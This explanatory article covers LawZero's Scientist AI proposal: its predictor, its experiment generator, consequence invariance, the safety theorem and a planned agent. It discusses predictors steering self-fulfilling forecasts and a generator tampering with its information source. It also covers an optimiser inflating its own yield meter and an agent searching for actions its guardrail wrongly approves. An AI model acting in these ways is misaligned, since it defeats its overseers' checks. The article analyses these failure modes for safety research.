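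The second part, the inference machine, averages the predictions of all the theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Suppose two theories of how a drug works fit the data equally well. One predicts a 1% chance of liver damage. The other predicts 40% but takes three more bits to state, so it gets one eighth as much weight. The weighted average is 5.3%. A system that used only the most probable theory would report 1% and miss most of the risk.

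Averaging over every possible theory would take far too much computation, so a neural network learns to approximate the result. The world model can supply much of the training data by simulating what would happen if each theory were true. The proposal compares this to Go. The game's rules fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large network, which can learn from simulated games. When the proposal appeared, researchers had tried these methods only on theories short enough that networks much smaller than the leading AI systems could handle them.

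The predictor keeps no memory between questions. Each question goes to a fresh copy, and identical questions get the same answer. This is meant to remove the lasting internal state that an agent would need to track its goals and situation. But a user could restore the memory by adding earlier answers and new observations to each question, and according to the proposal, this could turn the system into an agent.

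### How the experiment generator works

The third part scores an experiment by its expected information gain (EIG) about the theories. There are too many possible experiments to score them all, so the design trains one network to estimate the gain and another to propose experiments:

1. A rough version of the generator suggests an experiment, with some extra randomness so that it explores.
2. The world model draws a theory that is relevant to the experiment.
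3. The predictor draws an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and that someone runs the experiment.
4. The program divides the probability of that outcome under the chosen theory by its average probability under all the theories, and takes the logarithm.
5. After many such draws, an estimator network learns to predict the logarithm from the description of the experiment alone.
6. A second network, called a GFlowNet, learns to propose experiments, with the estimator's output as its reward.

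People then run some of the proposed experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle starts again.

In the earlier test, which picks out one of four equally likely theories, the logarithm is 2 bits when the program draws that theory and 0.42 bits when it draws any other. The estimator learns the average over many draws, which is the test's EIG. Once it has learned this average for many experiments, it can score a new one without simulating outcomes.

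A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, builds a proposal one choice at a time. Its training aims to make the probability of each finished proposal proportional to its reward. Suppose a chemist can use either of two catalysts at either of two temperatures:

| Experiment | Estimated gain (bits) | Chance of being proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst X at 20 degrees | 1.0 | 50% |
| Catalyst X at 60 degrees | 0.5 | 25% |
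| Catalyst Y at 20 degrees | 0.3 | 15% |
| Catalyst Y at 60 degrees | 0.2 | 10% |

The network first picks catalyst X 75% of the time, because X accounts for 1.5 of the 2 bits in the table. It then picks 20 degrees two-thirds of the time. With many more choices, the network can still build a proposal step by step without listing all the alternatives.

### Sampling instead of maximising

The generator is meant to replace a reinforcement-learning agent that would run experiments itself and learn from its successes. The generator can only suggest experiments, and it learns from calculations on the system's own theories. Deep Adaptive Design also trains on simulated experiments, but the generator is scored only on the next experiment.

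In the table, the GFlowNet's proposals gain 0.69 bits on average, while a program that always chose the best experiment would gain 1 bit. But sampling gives the laboratory a variety of proposals, which is useful when it runs experiments in batches. Sampling also limits the damage if the estimator greatly overrates one experiment. Suppose it estimates that a flawed experiment would gain 10 bits and that 100 sound ones would gain 0.5 bits each. A maximiser would choose the flawed experiment every time, while the GFlowNet would propose it 17% of the time.

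This protection weakens if designers make the generator more selective, which they may need to do. If one experiment would gain 1 bit and 1,000 others would gain 0.01 bits each, the GFlowNet would propose the best one only 9% of the time. The design requires only that more informative experiments be more likely, so designers could use the square of the gain as the reward, which would raise that figure to 91%. But squaring would also raise the share of the flawed experiment in the previous example from 17% to 80%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges a related danger, that sampling highly probable plans could resemble maximising a reward.

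The design therefore adds a guardrail that uses another copy of Scientist AI to check each proposal. The guardrail estimates the chance that the proposal would violate at least one of several plausible interpretations of a safety rule, and the system rejects the proposal if that chance is above a threshold.

### Does the whole loop plan?

During training, the generator learns from comparisons of experiments' predicted results. This is planning in the weakest sense, done in advance and with a horizon of one experiment. Once trained, the generator can propose an experiment without comparing alternatives.

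The results of each experiment go into the dataset and affect later proposals, so the loop of generator, people and laboratory has a memory even though the predictor doesn't. If people run whatever the generator proposes, the loop behaves much like a noisy version of greedy information gain. If they are trying to cure a disease, they can also choose the questions, buy equipment and run the proposals in a useful order. The whole loop then works toward an outcome over many experiments, but people do the long-range planning.

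Without that help, the loop can miss experiments that are useful only in combination, such as identifying both samples in the earlier two-sample problem. The 2025 design scores information about theories in general rather than about one narrow question, so it could avoid missing them, but it might run experiments on details that nobody needs.

Designers could have the generator propose several experiments at once. The pair of identifications would then score one bit, even on the narrow question. But the number of combinations would grow quickly, and the guardrail and the people would have longer plans to check.

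The loss from looking only one experiment ahead may often be small, as it was when Jiang and colleagues searched for drugs and alloys one candidate at a time. It could be much larger in the kind of project Barnett and Gillen describe. Building a better microscope doesn't by itself provide information about a disease, so a system that scores only the next experiment would assign it no value, and someone else would have to see that it was worth building.

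*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later description of the project, leaves experiments out of the core system. Given two theories that fit all past observations equally well, the system would average the two and would not look for an experiment to decide between them. An outside program could still get from the predictor the probability of each result under each theory and calculate EIG from these probabilities, much as BED-LLM did with GPT-4o. Ordinary code, which people could inspect, would then choose the experiment.

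### Treating claims as evidence

In July 2026, researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published a formal safety case for the predictor, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that their training method is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in what its answers bring about.

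Language models learn to continue human writing, so they can also learn to imitate the goals and deceptions in it. The LawZero method converts each piece of training text into a record that someone wrote it, with the source and date. It records a statement as fact only if it is a direct measurement, the result of a computation or proven.

The predictor then has to explain why people made the claims they did. One possible explanation is always that the claim is true. Suppose a chemist reports that a catalyst works, and the system initially gave a 20% probability that it does. If chemists would report success 90% of the time when such a catalyst works and 15% of the time when it doesn't, the probability rises to 60%. Ten articles that merely copied the report would not change the probability further, as long as the system recognised them as copies.

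In automated science, this could prevent the kind of mistake at issue in the A-Lab dispute. The announcement of 41 new compounds would go into the data as a claim, and the X-ray patterns as measurements. The system could then consider whether new compounds or faulty analysis explained the announcement. It would still need a good model of how the metals' positions affect the patterns.

### Consequence invariance

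A predictor could also become more accurate by changing the world to match its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then deliberately plays badly. To remove any incentive to do this, the training must be consequence invariant, which means it can't reward or select a predictor for what happens after people see its answers.

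Training instead compares the predictor's answers with evidence in a fixed dataset. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including the effects of publishing its own forecasts. Developers can add later observations to the dataset for a new round of training, but they can't choose between versions of the predictor by how well each version's forecasts turned out after release. This rules out a common way of improving software. For example, a laboratory couldn't keep whichever version had led to the most discoveries.

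The formal definition uses symmetry. If swapping the labels of future outcomes leaves the prior unchanged, training must treat the relabelled predictor exactly as it treated the original. Training therefore can't favour either of the swapped outcomes over the other.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a point that moves left or right at random along a line. People see the forecast before each move, and it affects the odds. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor should give. A predictor could therefore choose forecasts that pull the point towards a position on the right. A predictor that satisfies the symmetry condition can't do this, because it would have to pull equally hard towards the matching position on the left. But it could still pull the point towards the centre, which is its own mirror image.

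The experiment generator doesn't meet this requirement, because its reward is the information people would be expected to gain by running the experiment it proposes, which is a predicted consequence of its output. The safety case can apply to the predictor that supplies the generator's probabilities, but it doesn't show that the generator itself is safe.

### Putting agency in the outer code

The predictor gives only probabilities. A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides what questions to ask and whether to release the answers. The scaffold may take consequences into account, but only through explicit rules that people can audit, so any agency is supposed to be visible in its code.

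One of those rules is the guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing this number, the scaffold checks how likely harm would be with and without the release. If the release has a 30% chance of causing harm that would not otherwise happen, the scaffold withholds the answer.

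A readable program can still be dangerous if it has a badly chosen objective or too many available actions. The optimiser that turned up its own yield meter could have been written in clear code. Keeping agency in the outer code makes such problems easier to find, but someone still has to recognise them.

### What the safety theorem proves

The theorem concerns predictors that would cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would usually take many coordinated errors. The predictor would have to keep judging harmful actions safe, across many questions, while remaining accurate enough to do well in training. The theorem limits the probability that training produces such a predictor:

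P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

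Consequence invariance is a reason to expect C to be small, because training never directly rewards a predictor for causing harm. But the theorem assumes a bound on C rather than proving one, and the inequality follows from that assumption by simple algebra.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R might be small with a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to make 100 wrong safety judgments about each user. If 1% of predictors would make each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

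This number is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Whether they are independent matters a great deal, because one mistaken belief could cause many errors at once. If 1% of predictors wrongly treated a certain kind of reassurance as harmless, and the chatbot used that reassurance in every conversation, the share could be close to 1%.

Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

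### What the result leaves uncovered

The separate argument for accuracy assumes that, with enough data and computation, the predictor comes close to the true posterior, and that it correctly interprets the statements people ask about. The framework also assumes that the same causal laws will hold in the future as in the past, and that nobody has selected the data to produce a harmful result.

The guardrail might be inadequate even with a perfectly accurate posterior. The risk from each answer could be acceptably small, yet add up to a serious risk over a long series. In a laboratory, for example, several individually harmless experiments could together reveal how to make something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole series is safe.

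The result doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, isolated mistakes caused by too little data, or interactions between predictors. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of recovering information a neural network has learned but doesn't express in its outputs. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the safety case doesn't by itself cover larger agents built on the predictor.

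### Rewards, tampering and the need to act

The experiment generator is a GFlowNet trained on a reward, so it has a goal in the simple sense of a score to maximise or sample from, which here measures information. But that reward comes from a calculation, so interfering with the laboratory can't increase it. The score also covers only the next experiment, so it doesn't reward gathering resources for later ones.

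An informative experiment can still be harmful. Testing an unproven drug on patients might reveal more than testing it on cells, and a score based only on information would then favour testing on patients. The generator therefore depends on the guardrail, or on people, to reject such proposals.

The generator might also propose tampering with the source of its information. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* addresses this by excluding tampering from the experiments under consideration and treating the AI's own computations as outside the modelled world. Changing its own code then can't raise the generator's expected gain, because the modelled world contains no such change.

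This exclusion only works for interference the designers anticipated. It could also make some predictions less accurate. Suppose an experiment warms the room and makes a sensor drift. If the designers left the sensor out of the modelled world to prevent tampering, the system can't predict the drift and may mistake it for a property of the sample.

A system that only observes may also be unable to identify causes. The Chalmers yeast laboratory tested the hypothesis that yeast with less arginine resists caffeine better. Arginine might make caffeine more harmful, or some third factor might both lower arginine and protect the cell. Measurements of untreated yeast could fit either explanation, but adding arginine can help distinguish them.

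Bengio and colleagues' accuracy argument assumes that, as the dataset grows, it reveals as much about the true causes as all observable facts could. Records of other people's experiments can help meet this condition. If the records can't distinguish between two explanations, the predictor's output should show that both remain possible. Settling the question then requires someone to act, but the predictor doesn't have to be the one who does.

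CausaLab's results only partly support this division of labour. Data from ideal experiments improved GPT-5-mini's predictions but not its map of causes, so good experimental data may not be enough unless the system can also draw the right causal conclusions from it.

Relying on people to run experiments can be slow, especially when each is a short simulation. The 2025 proposal allows for narrow agents that operate equipment such as a drug-discovery robot, with Scientist AI checking their actions. This would reduce the delay, but if nobody reviewed the proposed experiments, safety would depend much more on Scientist AI's checks and on strict limits to what the robot could do.

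### Building an agent on the predictor

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio said that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is to design an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees. He accepted that companies want agents and that a predictor alone doesn't meet that demand. The new system would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on those estimates.

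This would reintroduce an outcome goal, but in a place where people could see it. If a laboratory asked for a pure compound by Friday, the agent would favour actions that made that outcome likely. The complete system would therefore prefer success to failure, even though the predictor inside it still would not.

Bengio warned that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find dangerous actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. For example, a guardrail that missed one dangerous action in 1,000 would stop nearly all of those an agent proposed by accident, but an agent that searched through 10,000 dangerous actions for ones that would pass would find about ten.

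One of Bengio's remedies is to have the predictor estimate how far to trust its answers, so that the system can reject any question it can't answer reliably. If this caught 90% of the guardrail's errors, the same search would still find about one action that passed by mistake. The remedy therefore has to work on the unusual cases a search would find, where neural networks are often least reliable.

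Bengio believes the mathematics behind the predictor can be extended to such an agent, but the July safety case doesn't include that extension. Most of the case for the predictor itself also still needs testing. Bengio and colleagues list tests of the data conversion, the predictor's caution and its understanding of language as future work. LawZero has published experiments on existing language models, including one in which Qwen3-32B often correctly identified which of two kinds of disturbance researchers had applied to its internal activity. That experiment is relevant to whether models can detect that they are in training, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI design.

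LawZero can reuse much of the technology behind today's language models, but training a full-scale predictor from scratch would be expensive. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports that the organisation has raised about $35 million.
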